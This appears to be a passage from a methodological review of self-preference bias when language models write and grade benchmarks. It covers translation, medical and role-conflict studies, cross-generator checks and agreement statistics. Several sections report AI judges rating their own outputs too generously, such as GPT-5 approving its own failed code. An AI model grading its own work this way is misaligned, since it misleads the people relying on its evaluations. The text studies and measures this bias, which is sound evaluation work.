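When Claude does well on a benchmark it both wrote and judged, the texts may suit Claude as a translator, or Claude may judge its own translations too generously. The combined score can't separate these two explanations, so Xu and colleagues also tested each role alone.

To isolate the effect of writing the texts, the researchers kept the model-written texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a program trained to rate translations. Google developed both MetricX-QE and Gemini, but a constant bias toward Gemini's translations would apply to all three sets of texts and largely cancel out in the formula. To isolate the effect of judging, the researchers had the models grade translations of human-written sentences from FLORES-200, a standard translation test.

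| Self-bias, into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 | −0.152 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 | −0.349 |
| Writing and judging | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 | −0.368 |

Average self-bias more than doubles when the model that writes the benchmark also judges the answers, compared with writing alone. It is barely worse than when the model judges human-written texts. The effects of writing and judging are not additive in Xu and colleagues' results, although they describe them that way. Adding the two effects would give −0.426 for Gemini and −0.682 for GPT-4.1, but both models show less self-bias in the combined role than from judging alone. Only Claude's combined figure exceeds the sum of its two separate effects.

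The rows are not strictly comparable, though. Xu and colleagues note that the human-written sentences differ from the generated texts. MetricX-QE scores are also more finely graded than whole grades from 1 to 6, so they should tie less often, and their ranks can spread further apart. A cleaner design would have every model judge the translations of every model's texts. This would separate the effect of the writer from that of the judge on the same texts and scale, and would require only more grading.

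### Asking for variety and getting repetition

Xu and colleagues looked for features of the texts that would help the model that wrote them. One possibility is that a model avoids writing what it can't translate. The main prompt asked for a text and its translation together. When they asked for the text alone, the MetricX-QE score (lower is better) worsened from 2.73 to 8.49 for Gemini's Bemba texts but only from 3.89 to 4.07 for Claude's. Having to supply a translation seems to have led Gemini to write easier texts.

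However, easier texts may help every translator, which would be a difficulty effect. Xu and colleagues don't report how the rivals' translations of the same texts changed. Self-bias also persisted when the models didn't write the accompanying translation. On Bemba, it averaged −0.510 across the three models, compared with −0.470 when they wrote both the text and the translation.

Repetition is a second possible cause. Each request specified a randomly chosen topic, subtopic, style and length to make the texts varied. To test whether this worked, Xu and colleagues took each text and found the five most similar texts by the same model and the five most similar by each of the other models. They used chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. In Bemba, each model's texts scored 2 to 6 points higher against its own other texts than against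 other models' texts. In English, the gap to the closest other model was 0.3 points or less for Gemini and Claude, and 1.9 for GPT-4.1.

This is an unusual failure of prompt adherence. The generator writes each text in a separate request, without access to the other 199, so every text can meet its own requirements while the set lacks the required variety. A builder who checks items one at a time will miss the problem. The repetition damages validity because a test full of one model's stock phrases measures how well translators handle those phrases, which may be a poor guide to their Bemba in general.

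Other texts clearly failed to follow the prompt, which asked for coherent writing. Xu and colleagues counted a text as degenerate if it had at least ten repeating four-word sequences. By that rule, 22.3% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba were degenerate, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts begins sensibly with the uses of mobile phones, then repeats a single word dozens of times. A benchmark builder can find and remove such texts with a short program.

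### How much the repetition explains

A model might handle its own degenerate texts better than other models do. When Gemini translated the text about phones, it dropped the repetition and produced a normal English paragraph, but this was rare. Gemini wrote 89 degenerate texts in the two languages, and the published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition in 12 of them, GPT-4.1 in 8 and Claude in 5. For GPT-4.1's 23 degenerate texts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini each removed the repetition in 4 and Claude in 5.

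Degenerate texts are a serious fault in a benchmark, but Gemini's 12 repairs can explain only a small part of the self-bias. Even if each repair lifted Gemini from third place to first, its average rank over all 400 texts would improve by only 12 × 2/400 = 0.06, while its self-bias in these languages was about −0.34. Claude wrote no degenerate texts and still had the largest self-bias when it wrote and judged.

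Xu and colleagues also tested whether more varied texts reduce self-bias. From each model's 200 texts in each language, they selected the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random.

| Self-bias, Aymara and Bemba into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most repetitive texts | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| 50 random texts | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
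| 50 most varied texts | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The difference in self-bias between the most repetitive and most varied texts is statistically significant for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT-4.1. A benchmark builder, however, would be choosing between the most varied texts and an ordinary sample. Filtering for variety removes about a quarter of the self-bias found in an ordinary sample for Gemini and almost none for the others, and it discards three-quarters of the items. This is not surprising if most of the self-bias comes from judging, because the filter changes the texts but not the judge.

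### Misreading the same sentence twice

Self-bias almost disappeared when the models translated from English. The six values for translation into Bemba and Aymara lie between −0.15 and 0.14 and average close to zero. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the models' English texts.

A model's stock phrases can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in judging human-written texts. The self-bias from judging was −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT-4.1 and −0.30 for Claude into English, and −0.11, +0.05 and +0.10 out of English.

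Another explanation is that the judges misunderstood the source. Without a reference translation, a judge has to interpret the Bemba sentence itself. If Claude misreads the sentence the same way when translating and when judging, it will rate its own mistake as accurate and a rival's correct translation as wrong. Its misreading then works like a wrong answer key, and Yuan and colleagues found that wrong answer keys cause more self-bias than wording or topics do. All three models understand English well, so they would seldom misread an English source. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but bilingual readers could check the sentences on which the judges disagree most.

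A judge that understands a question poorly can also appear to prefer its own answers when it is only guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, had judges choose between their own wrong answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of being better, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with this correction, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

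A summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives translation into a language the judge barely knows as an example of unreliable judging. A judge that guesses helps every weak translator, but one that repeatedly misreads the language in the same way helps itself and any rival that makes the same mistake. Xu and colleagues compare a model's rank on its own benchmark with its rank on others, so random guessing alone wouldn't make every model rank first on its own benchmark.

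### Two biased rivals as the yardstick

The formula uses the average of the rivals' rankings as a stand-in for the true ranking. With three models, that average comes from two rivals, each of which also favours itself. When a judge moves itself up a ranking, it pushes the others down, which affects their measured self-bias.

Suppose three translators are equally good and never tie. GPT-4.1 and Claude each rank themselves 0.2 places too high, and Gemini judges fairly. Both biased judges then rank their two rivals 0.1 places too low on average, so the formula gives Gemini a self-bias of −0.1 that it doesn't have. If all three rank themselves 0.2 places too high, each gets a self-bias of −0.3. In general, when $n$ models all move themselves up by the same amount $s$, the measured value is

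$$-s\,\frac{n}{n-1}$$

The same arithmetic applies to the averages in Xu and colleagues' table if each rank is measured relative to its benchmark's average. The models placed themselves 0.245 above the average, and the remaining third of the measured 0.368 comes from placing the other models lower. So the models did favour themselves as a group, but the figure for any one of them also depends on the other models' behaviour. Human rankings of these three models from WMT25, an annual translation competition, would have been a better baseline.

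The problem is smaller with more models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same measure, with the sign reversed, to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. With eight models the factor is only 8/7, so the models moved their own answers up by about 1.07 places.

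The measure also separates favouritism from merit. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges placed them about second on average, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in 18.8% of comparisons, yet ranked itself 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places.

### Self-bias in English

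People wrote the medical questions in English, so judging alone can produce a substantial self-bias even in a language the models know well. Removing the scoring criteria left the average almost unchanged at 1.26 places, and telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by 0.09. A plausible reason for the self-bias is that each model writes and judges answers by its own standard of a good medical answer. The physicians' review was incomplete, so Ansari and colleagues couldn't determine which judges' preferences were medically sound.

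Xu and colleagues were more optimistic about widely used languages. They repeated their experiment with open-ended questions modelled on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The models wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers. Averaged over English and Korean, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini (+0.025) and Claude (−0.017). Averaged over Bemba and Aymara, it was farther from zero for both Gemini (−0.301) and Claude (−0.125).

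GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this account. Its self-bias was almost the same in English (−0.205), Korean (−0.208) and Bemba (−0.218). Xu and colleagues' summary of the English and Korean results gives figures only for the other two models. Using English may remove errors caused by poor understanding, but it doesn't stop a judge from preferring its own kind of answer.

### Estimating a judge's bias apart from quality

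Human ratings offer a yardstick that doesn't depend on the competing models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts, which asked for summaries or answers to questions. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models rated the answers too. A regression then predicts the rating from judge $j$ using the average human score $S$:

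$$\text{rating}=\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{own answer}]+\lambda_F\,\mathbf{1}[\text{relative's answer}]+\text{error}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the amount the judge adds to every rating, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its ratings follow the human scores. The judge's self-bias, $\gamma_j$, is the amount it adds for its own answers, and $\lambda_F$ is the amount it adds for answers from other models in its family. A further term, omitted here, adjusts for the quality being rated. If $\delta_j$ is 0, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and two answers each have a human score of 0.5, the judge rates the one from a model outside its family 0.40 and its own 0.65.

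The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own model families. The effects were small, around 0.02 for the strongest models on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also only about 0.02 apart, so the bias could decide which of them came first.

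This method depends on the accuracy of the human scores. If GPT-4o's answers are better than those scores indicate, GPT-4o may rate them above the prediction because they deserve it, and the regression would treat the difference as self-bias. This is a real risk here because the raters' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they got similar results when they replaced the human scores with ratings from models outside the family under study. They could also have added a term for each writer, which would absorb any quality that is reflected in all the judges' ratings but not in the human scores.

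In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judges' apparent preference for their own work disappeared after the analysis adjusted for quality and excluded the two judges, out of ten, that barely distinguished good work from bad. A builder therefore can't assume that a judge has a bias just because a different judge showed it on another task.

### When one generator is still usable

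Xu and colleagues consider a single generator reliable when it tests models much weaker than itself. On Bemba, their three models each wrote and judged a benchmark for Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B. All three benchmarks ranked the tested models in that order, with average ranks of about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4, although GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen about a quarter of a place lower than the other two judges did.

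This is useful evidence, although it covers only one language. The generator was not one of the evaluated models, so it never judged its own answers, and the gaps between the models were large. The evidence doesn't show that the ranking would hold if the models were closely matched, or if one of them came from the same model family as the judge.

Their other condition is to write the texts in languages that the models know well. They tried Chinese-to-English translation, and every translator scored at least 5.998 out of 6 on Gemini's benchmark. These scores left almost no room for self-bias, but they were also too close together to usefully distinguish the translators. The results for GPT-4.1 and the medical judges are further reasons not to rely on this condition alone.

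More precise criteria don't fully solve the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether answers met yes-or-no requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a code test. On the code tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve its own failed code as to approve failed code from unrelated models. That ratio makes the bias look larger than it is, because 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right and its own failures may have been harder to spot. Still, most of the twelve judges showed some self-preference on code.

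A majority vote by judges from five model families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following test but did not eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues found that the judges' quality contributed more to this reduction than the variety of families. A builder who replaces the generator with a panel of judges should therefore first check that its members can judge the task.

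## Checks that swap the generator and test the models again

Using a panel of judges changes only who marks the answers. To find out whether the model that wrote the items has biased the scores, a benchmark builder can have a second model write the items again and then retest the evaluated models. Builders who publish such a cross-generator check usually conclude that their choice of generator made no difference. The strength of that conclusion depends on which of the generator's jobs the second model took over, who supplied the answer key, and how small an advantage the check could have detected.

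### The same patients in another model's words

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built a benchmark of 1,268 invented patients from medical exam questions. It tests how well models list a patient's diagnoses from the chart, summarise the chart, pick out the sections relevant to a given diagnosis, and work out what a doctor wanted to know from a vaguely worded scan order. Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 wrote the patients' profiles and parts of their notes. It was also tested on the benchmark and scored highest at listing diagnoses, with 73.2 out of 100 against 70.3 for GPT 5.3.

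For the check, GPT 5.3 rewrote the profiles and notes of 100 patients. The diagnoses, findings, laboratory values, order of events and answer keys stayed the same, because they come from a structured record created before any model writes the chart. Four models were tested on both versions: Kimi, GPT 5.3, and two that had written neither, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM 5. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when GPT 5.3 wrote the charts.

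| Evaluated model | Diagnoses | Summaries | Relevant sections | Scan orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | +2.5 | −0.4 | −7.4 | −3.2 |
| GPT 5.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −14.4 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −8.7 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5 | −2.1 | +2.7 | −5.8 | −4.1 |

If Kimi benefited from reading its own text, it should have lost more than the two outsiders. Averaged over the four tasks, it lost 2.1 points and they lost 2.4. GPT 5.3 lost 4.2 points on charts it had written itself. The two-by-two contrast between Kimi and GPT 5.3 is therefore about −2 points, so neither model shows any sign of benefiting from its own wording.

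The check was small, with each score based on 48 to 135 items. Only Claude's 8.7-point loss was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT 5.3's 14.4-point loss was not, so a self-bias of several points on that task could easily have gone unnoticed. Park and colleagues chose 5 points as the margin for treating two versions as equivalent. Kimi's published lead over GPT 5.3 in diagnosis is only 2.9 points, so a self-bias large enough to create that whole lead would fall within the margin.

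They also compared the order of the four models. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.80 on three tasks, which means that two adjacent models swapped places. A random order would do at least that well one time in six, so a single 0.80 is weak evidence, though three together are more convincing. The correlation was −0.40 for finding relevant sections, where the models' scores are so close that small changes can reorder them.

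The losses on that task are still large. On the full benchmark, ten models' scores for finding relevant sections span only 9.2 points, while the four models lost between 5.8 and 14.4 points when the writer changed. Park and colleagues interpret this as a difficulty effect. Alternatively, the fixed key may no longer fit the text. The key grades each section by the findings it should contain. If GPT 5.3 moved a symptom from one section to another, a model that correctly picked the new section would be marked wrong. A builder can test for this by searching each rewritten section for the findings that the key assigns to it.

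### What fixed answer keys leave untested

Keeping the keys fixed isolates the effect of wording. But Yuan and colleagues found that wording matters much less than wrong answer keys. Kimi had a large part in making the keys for *Synthetic Hospital*. It read the exam questions, listed the diagnoses and findings in each, and labelled every finding as key, supporting, background or distractor. Those labels determine what a good summary has to mention. Kimi also judged how strongly each finding points to each diagnosis.

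Software then matched Kimi's diagnoses to standard medical codes. For 83% of the diagnoses, it kept the code Kimi had suggested because that code was a valid entry in the official list. This step therefore mostly confirmed that the codes existed, and it could have missed valid codes for the wrong disease.

If Kimi prioritises findings differently from other models, and does so in the same way when it labels findings and when it summarises a chart, its summaries would match the key better than equally good summaries by other models. GPT 5.3 didn't change the labels, so this advantage would be the same in both versions and the check would miss it, however large it was. Claude's summaries scored higher than Kimi's on the full benchmark, 55.0 against 53.2, so any such advantage wasn't enough to put Kimi first.

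Testing this would take little work. GPT 5.3 could label the findings for the same 100 patients, and Park and colleagues could score their existing summaries against both sets of labels. If Kimi's lead over the outsiders shrank under GPT 5.3's labels, the original labels would be the likely cause.

### An unchanged order and a six-point contrast

*ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how models weigh one social role against another. In one story, a judge is sitting down with the file for a routine hearing two weeks away when he learns that his son has been caught stealing a chocolate bar. The model has to say whether he should act first as a father or as a judge. The answer key favours the more urgent situation, which here is the son's.

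GPT-4.1 did all the writing. It listed what people expect of 65 roles, invented situations at three levels of urgency, and combined pairs of situations into 13,914 stories. Three of the researchers had to agree on each set of expectations and situations before using it.

For a given pair of roles, let $p_{\text{high}}$ be the share of stories in which a model picks the first role when that role's situation is the more urgent one. The shares $p_{\text{equal}}$ and $p_{\text{low}}$ cover the stories in which it is equally or less urgent. The score adds up the squared distances from the ideal shares, averaged over all pairs:

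$$S=100\left[\overline{(p_{\text{high}}-1)^2}+\overline{(p_{\text{equal}}-0.5)^2}+\overline{p_{\text{low}}^{\,2}}\right]$$

For the check, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a second version of the benchmark, and four models were tested on both versions. Lower scores are better. A model that always follows urgency scores 0, and one that always picks the same role from each pair scores 125.

| Evaluated model | GPT-4.1's version | Gemini 2.5 Flash's version | Change |
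|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |

The order is the same in both versions, and Gemini beats GPT-4.1 even on GPT-4.1's stories. Shin and colleagues conclude that the generator has no advantage on its own benchmark. But GPT-4.1 trails Gemini by 1.20 points on its own stories and by 7.24 on Gemini's, so the two-by-two contrast is

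$$(73.49-66.25)-(73.26-72.06)=6.04 \text{ points}$$

in favour of each model's own stories. That is half the distance between Gemini's 66.25 and the 79.31 of the weakest model in the same column, and it left the order untouched. An unchanged order can't rule out self-bias when the model with the larger advantage was already ahead.

The two smaller models' results help to split the 6 points between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Their scores rose by 1.10 and 1.04 on Gemini's version, which suggests that its stories were about a point easier. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 5.81, about 4.7 points more than the easier stories would explain. GPT-4.1 should also have gained about a point but lost 0.23, so its advantage on its own stories is about 1.3 points. That advantage affects the main results, because the published benchmark consists of GPT-4.1's stories. Without it, Gemini's lead there would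 be about 2.5 points instead of 1.2.

The smaller models aren't fully independent of the larger ones, since they come from the same two companies. But the contrast between them is almost exactly zero, so there is no sign that they share the larger models' advantages. Shin and colleagues give no margins of error, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much the set-up can affect scores. When they put the question to GPT-4.1 in two other ways, its score worsened by 2.1 and 2.5 points. Its 1.3-point advantage is smaller than either change and could be an accident of the set-up, while Gemini's 4.7-point advantage is harder to dismiss.

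It's also unclear how much of the benchmark Gemini generated. If it wrote only the stories, the urgency levels stayed fixed and the 6 points come from the storytelling. If it also generated the situations, it determined which ones counted as urgent, and its later answers may simply match its own earlier judgments.

Even when the situations are fixed, the story written around them can change the right answer. In one published example, a courier is running slightly late with a parcel (lowest urgency) while an online forum for election candidates is starting (middle urgency). GPT-4.1's story adds that the customer is waiting for her medication, which the prompt didn't mention. Many readers would now put the delivery first, but the answer key still ranks the forum first. Human annotators agreed with the urgency labels in 98% of 300 sampled cases, but they compared short descriptions of the situations,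 not the finished stories. A generator that embellishes less would produce fewer wrong keys, and this alone could raise every model's score.

Some of the ten models in Shin and colleagues' main test did no worse than chance, although the paper concludes that all ten did worse. It gives 50 as the score for random answers, which would be right if each share came from a very large number of stories. Each pair of roles has only nine stories, three for each urgency relation, so a model that answered each one at random would score about 75. The ten models scored between 72 and 86.

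### A swap in which neither generator takes the test

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searches for questions that a particular model gets wrong. A generator starts from an existing benchmark, writes a new question, and finds the reference answer using web search or Python code. GPT-5.2 then marks the evaluated model's answer. Next, the system either writes more questions similar to those the model failed or moves to a new topic, so each evaluated model gets a different set of questions.

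GPT-5.2 is also the usual generator. For the check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B each replaced it and generated everything, including the reference answers. Four models answered about 400 questions from each replacement.

| Average error rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions | Llama 3.3 70B's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
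| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Neither generator is among the four evaluated models, so the check would not detect self-bias, however large. It does show that the ranking depends on which model writes the questions. Gemini has the lowest error rate on Claude's questions but ties for the second-highest on Llama's. With 400 questions, chance would normally move an average by no more than 5 points, and Gemini's moved by 25. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the relative trends as consistent, which is true mainly of Ministral, the weakest model on both sets of questions.

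The main experiment, which used GPT-5.2 as the generator, adds a third comparison between DeepSeek and Gemini. Over the same four source benchmarks, DeepSeek's error rate averages 42% and Gemini's 44%. Gemini is therefore 2 points worse than DeepSeek on GPT-5.2's questions, 10 points better on Claude's, and level with it on Llama's.

Llama's questions produced the most errors for every model, although Llama is the weaker of the two generators. Wrong reference answers may be part of the reason, because a correct reply then counts as a failure. The search would make this worse, because it generates more questions on topics where the evaluated model seems to fail, including those where the generator keeps getting the answer wrong. In a human check, about 94% of the reference answers were correct, but Huang and colleagues don't break this down by generator.

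Wrong reference answers can't fully explain why the average error rate rose from 40% on Claude's questions to 55% on Llama's. If all of Claude's reference answers were right, about a quarter of Llama's would have to be wrong to account for the whole rise. Each model's accuracy would then fall by about the same proportion, but Gemini's fell by 36% and Ministral's by 13%.

GPT-5.2's self-bias is the one that matters in practice. Its error rate was 29% in a separate set of results on successive OpenAI models. If GPT-5.2 also wrote those questions, it beat DeepSeek and Gemini by an average of 14 points on its own questions, compared with 4 on Claude's and 10 on Llama's. That would suggest an advantage of about 7 points. But GPT-4o mini's error rate on programming questions is 76% in one of the two sets of results and 65% in the other. Since the same model's error rate can differ by 11 points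 between experiments, a 7-point advantage is weak evidence of self-bias.

### Subtracting ability as well as difficulty

When many models both write and answer questions, the comparison doesn't have to depend on a single pair. In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues had six models write questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and the understanding of other people's thoughts, and two more models wrote computer science questions in English. The models wrote 16,669 items, and panels of ten or twelve models produced 170,580 graded answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers that a program couldn't match to the key, which made up about 22% of the answers to items that passed the filters.

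The English computer science set, with 2,051 usable items and figures for eight model families, shows how easily a measure of self-bias can mislead. The simplest measure is a family's score on its own items minus the whole panel's average score on those items. A more careful one is the family's score on its own items minus its score on other families' items. The last column of the table gives the second measure minus how much easier the family's items were for the panel.

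| Family | Lead over the panel on its own items | Own items minus others' items | Also adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4.0 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen | +1.8 | −3.1 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | +3.3 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +4.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Doubao | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Gemini | −1.9 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Llama | −6.9 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Claude | −6.7 | −9.1 | −6.1 |

The first column doesn't subtract general ability. Grok leads the panel by 4.7 points on its own items, but it does equally well on the other generators' items, so this lead isn't evidence of self-bias. Llama's models trail the panel by 6.9 points on Llama's items because they are the weakest in the panel overall. An index built this way gives strong families a positive value even when they have no self-bias, and it could hide a self-bias of several points in a weak family.

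The second column, the measure that Zheng and colleagues report, corrects for ability. Six of the eight families have a small positive gap, but most of the larger gaps belong to families that wrote easier items, so difficulty may explain much of what looks like a mild but widespread self-bias. After adjustment for difficulty, seven of the eight gaps are within about a point of zero. The gaps of GPT and Doubao shrink, and those of Gemini and Llama turn negative.

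The adjustment is approximate, because the panel's average covers only items that a program could mark. Sampling error alone gives each family's gap a margin of 2 to 5 points, depending on how many items and models the family has. So this check could have missed a self-bias of 2 points in GPT or 4 in Doubao. Claude's gap of −6.1 points is just outside its margin of 5.4. With eight families, a result that extreme would turn up by chance about one time in five.

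### How much the quality of items differs

Swapping generators also changes how many faulty items enter a benchmark. Automatic checks by Zheng and colleagues removed between 3.5% and 14.1% of items, depending on the generator. This range is narrower than the one Bakhtiari and colleagues saw with their two generators.

The table also gives each writer's average discrimination, which is the correlation between answering an item correctly and doing well on the rest. A useful item has a clearly positive value, because stronger models tend to get it right. The last column shows how many items at least one of two human reviewers judged to have a fatal flaw.

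| Generator | Items removed | Average discrimination | Fatal flaws in the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 1 of 24 |
| DeepSeek | 7.8% | 0.213 | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 2 of 25 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 0 of 22 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 2 of 25 |

Qwen's items failed the automatic checks four times as often as GPT-5 mini's. Zheng and colleagues also report that generators with more faulty items tend to produce less discriminating items, with a correlation of −0.62. That correlation is based on the six rows of the table, and it weakens to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini. The data are therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5 mini was the best of these generators than that faulty items and poor discrimination generally go together.

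A model's average is also a poor predictor of how it will do on a particular benchmark, so a builder who picks a generator from a general ranking could easily pick the wrong one. Qwen comes last in the table on both automatic measures, but on computer science in Chinese the checks removed only 5.0% of its items, and those that remained were the most discriminating of all, at 0.434. Llama lost 6.4% of its computer science items in English and 23.9% in Chinese.

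How often items failed the checks depended as much on what the prompt asked for as on which model wrote them. The prompt asked for five levels of difficulty, and the checks removed 4% of the items written for the easiest level and 20% of those for the hardest. About a quarter of the items were meant to exploit a weakness in the models' reasoning, and 19% of these failed, compared with 8% of ordinary items. Multiple-choice questions with one right answer failed 6% of the time, and those with several right answers failed 20% of the time. So two generators that look equally reliable on easy questions may differ on the hard ones that benchmark builders usually want.

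The human check was too small to rank the generators. A generator with no flawed items out of 25 could have a true flaw rate of around 11%. The reviewers also rarely agreed on which items were bad. They gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the 146 items, but nearly always that the item was fine. The published figures imply that at least one reviewer found a fatal flaw in five items, and that both did in only one of them.

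Another warning sign is negative discrimination, which an item has when models that did well on the other items were more likely to get it wrong. A wrong answer key produces this pattern, but with only ten or twelve models it also happens by chance. The share of such items ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5 mini to 12.3% for Qwen.

### What a sound check needs

A cross-generator check needs far more items than most builders have used. Suppose two generators each write $n$ items, and that on a share $D$ of them exactly one of the two models is right. If the models are about equally good, the standard error of the two-by-two contrast is roughly

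$$\sqrt{\frac{2D}{n}}$$

The table assumes that $D$ is 30%. The middle column gives the 95% margin of error, and the last gives the true contrast that a check would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Items from each generator | Margin of error | Contrast it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±15 points | 22 points |
| 300 | ±9 points | 13 points |
| 1,000 | ±5 points | 7 points |
| 2,000 | ±3 points | 5 points |

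The 300 extra items in IndustrialKnowEval would therefore reveal only a large self-bias. Even with about 600 tasks per generator, the later DevBench analysis has a margin of about 6 points for any one pair of models. A builder can narrow the margin without writing more items by having both generators work from the same source material, as in *Synthetic Hospital*. The two versions of an item then tend to be hard for the same models, so much of the random variation cancels out. Writing more items is also cheap. BenchMaker's items cost half a cent each with GPT-4o mini, so 2,000 would cost about $10, and most of the expense is in checking them.

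Several of the evaluated models should have no connection to either generator, so that their scores can be used to estimate how much of the contrast is due to each generator. One such model isn't enough, because it may be weak on a topic that one generator favours. The unconnected models should also be about as strong as the generators, since a much weaker model can react differently to a change in difficulty. Shin and colleagues had only smaller models from the generators' families, so Park and colleagues' two unconnected models are the better choice.

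A builder should use the second generator in two stages. First, it rewrites the text while the answer keys stay fixed, and someone confirms that the keys still fit it. This measures the effect of wording. Then it supplies the keys as well, which adds the effect of wrong keys. A builder who runs only the first stage can show that the generator's style doesn't matter, but not that the benchmark is free of self-bias.

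A builder should publish the contrast with its margin of error, in both percentage points and log-odds, and not just report that the order held. The builder can estimate the margin by drawing source documents at random, with replacement, as many times as there are documents, then recalculating the contrast from all the items that belong to the drawn documents. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how much the contrast varies. Treating items from the same document as independent would make the margin look too small. If the result is an advantage of 2 points with a range from −3 to 7, readers know that a 3-point lead for the generator may not be real.

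## Comparing model-written benchmarks with human-written ones

A cross-generator check can't detect a fault that both generators share. For example, if all models write narrower questions than people ask, two model-written benchmarks could produce similar rankings and favour neither generator, yet both could rank models in the wrong order for real users. To find this kind of fault, a builder has to compare the benchmark with one that people wrote.

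### Agreement testing

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, describe the usual method, benchmark agreement testing. The builder runs the same models on the new benchmark and on an established one, then correlates the results. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Kendall's tau uses only the order. If both benchmarks put $C$ pairs of models in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, with no ties, then

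$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

*Benchmark^2* (2026) averages a benchmark's tau with each of the other benchmarks in its field and counts more than 0.7 as high agreement, 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate and anything lower as low. These cut-offs mean little when there are few models. Four models form six pairs, so one swapped pair lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, which counts as moderate.

Pearson's correlation has the opposite problem, because it can stay high even when the order of the models is wrong where it matters. In this invented example, six models have scores on both benchmarks.

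| Model | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 35 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 60 |
| D | 78 | 86 |
| E | 80 | 84 |
| F | 82 | 82 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.99 because the large differences between weak and strong models dominate it. But the three strongest models are in reverse order, and a company choosing a model is probably choosing among those three. Kendall's tau is 0.60 over all six models and −1 over the top three.

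*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) provides a real example of a narrow range. It tests how well benchmark scores predict a model's later success at scoring other models' answers. Some benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with overall success, but correlations were relatively low for the chat category, where every model scored between 90% and 95%.

A high correlation can also hide a bias towards particular models. *LiveBench* (2024) had a correlation of 0.88 with Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4 judges the answers, but two versions of GPT-4 did substantially better on Arena-Hard than on LiveBench.

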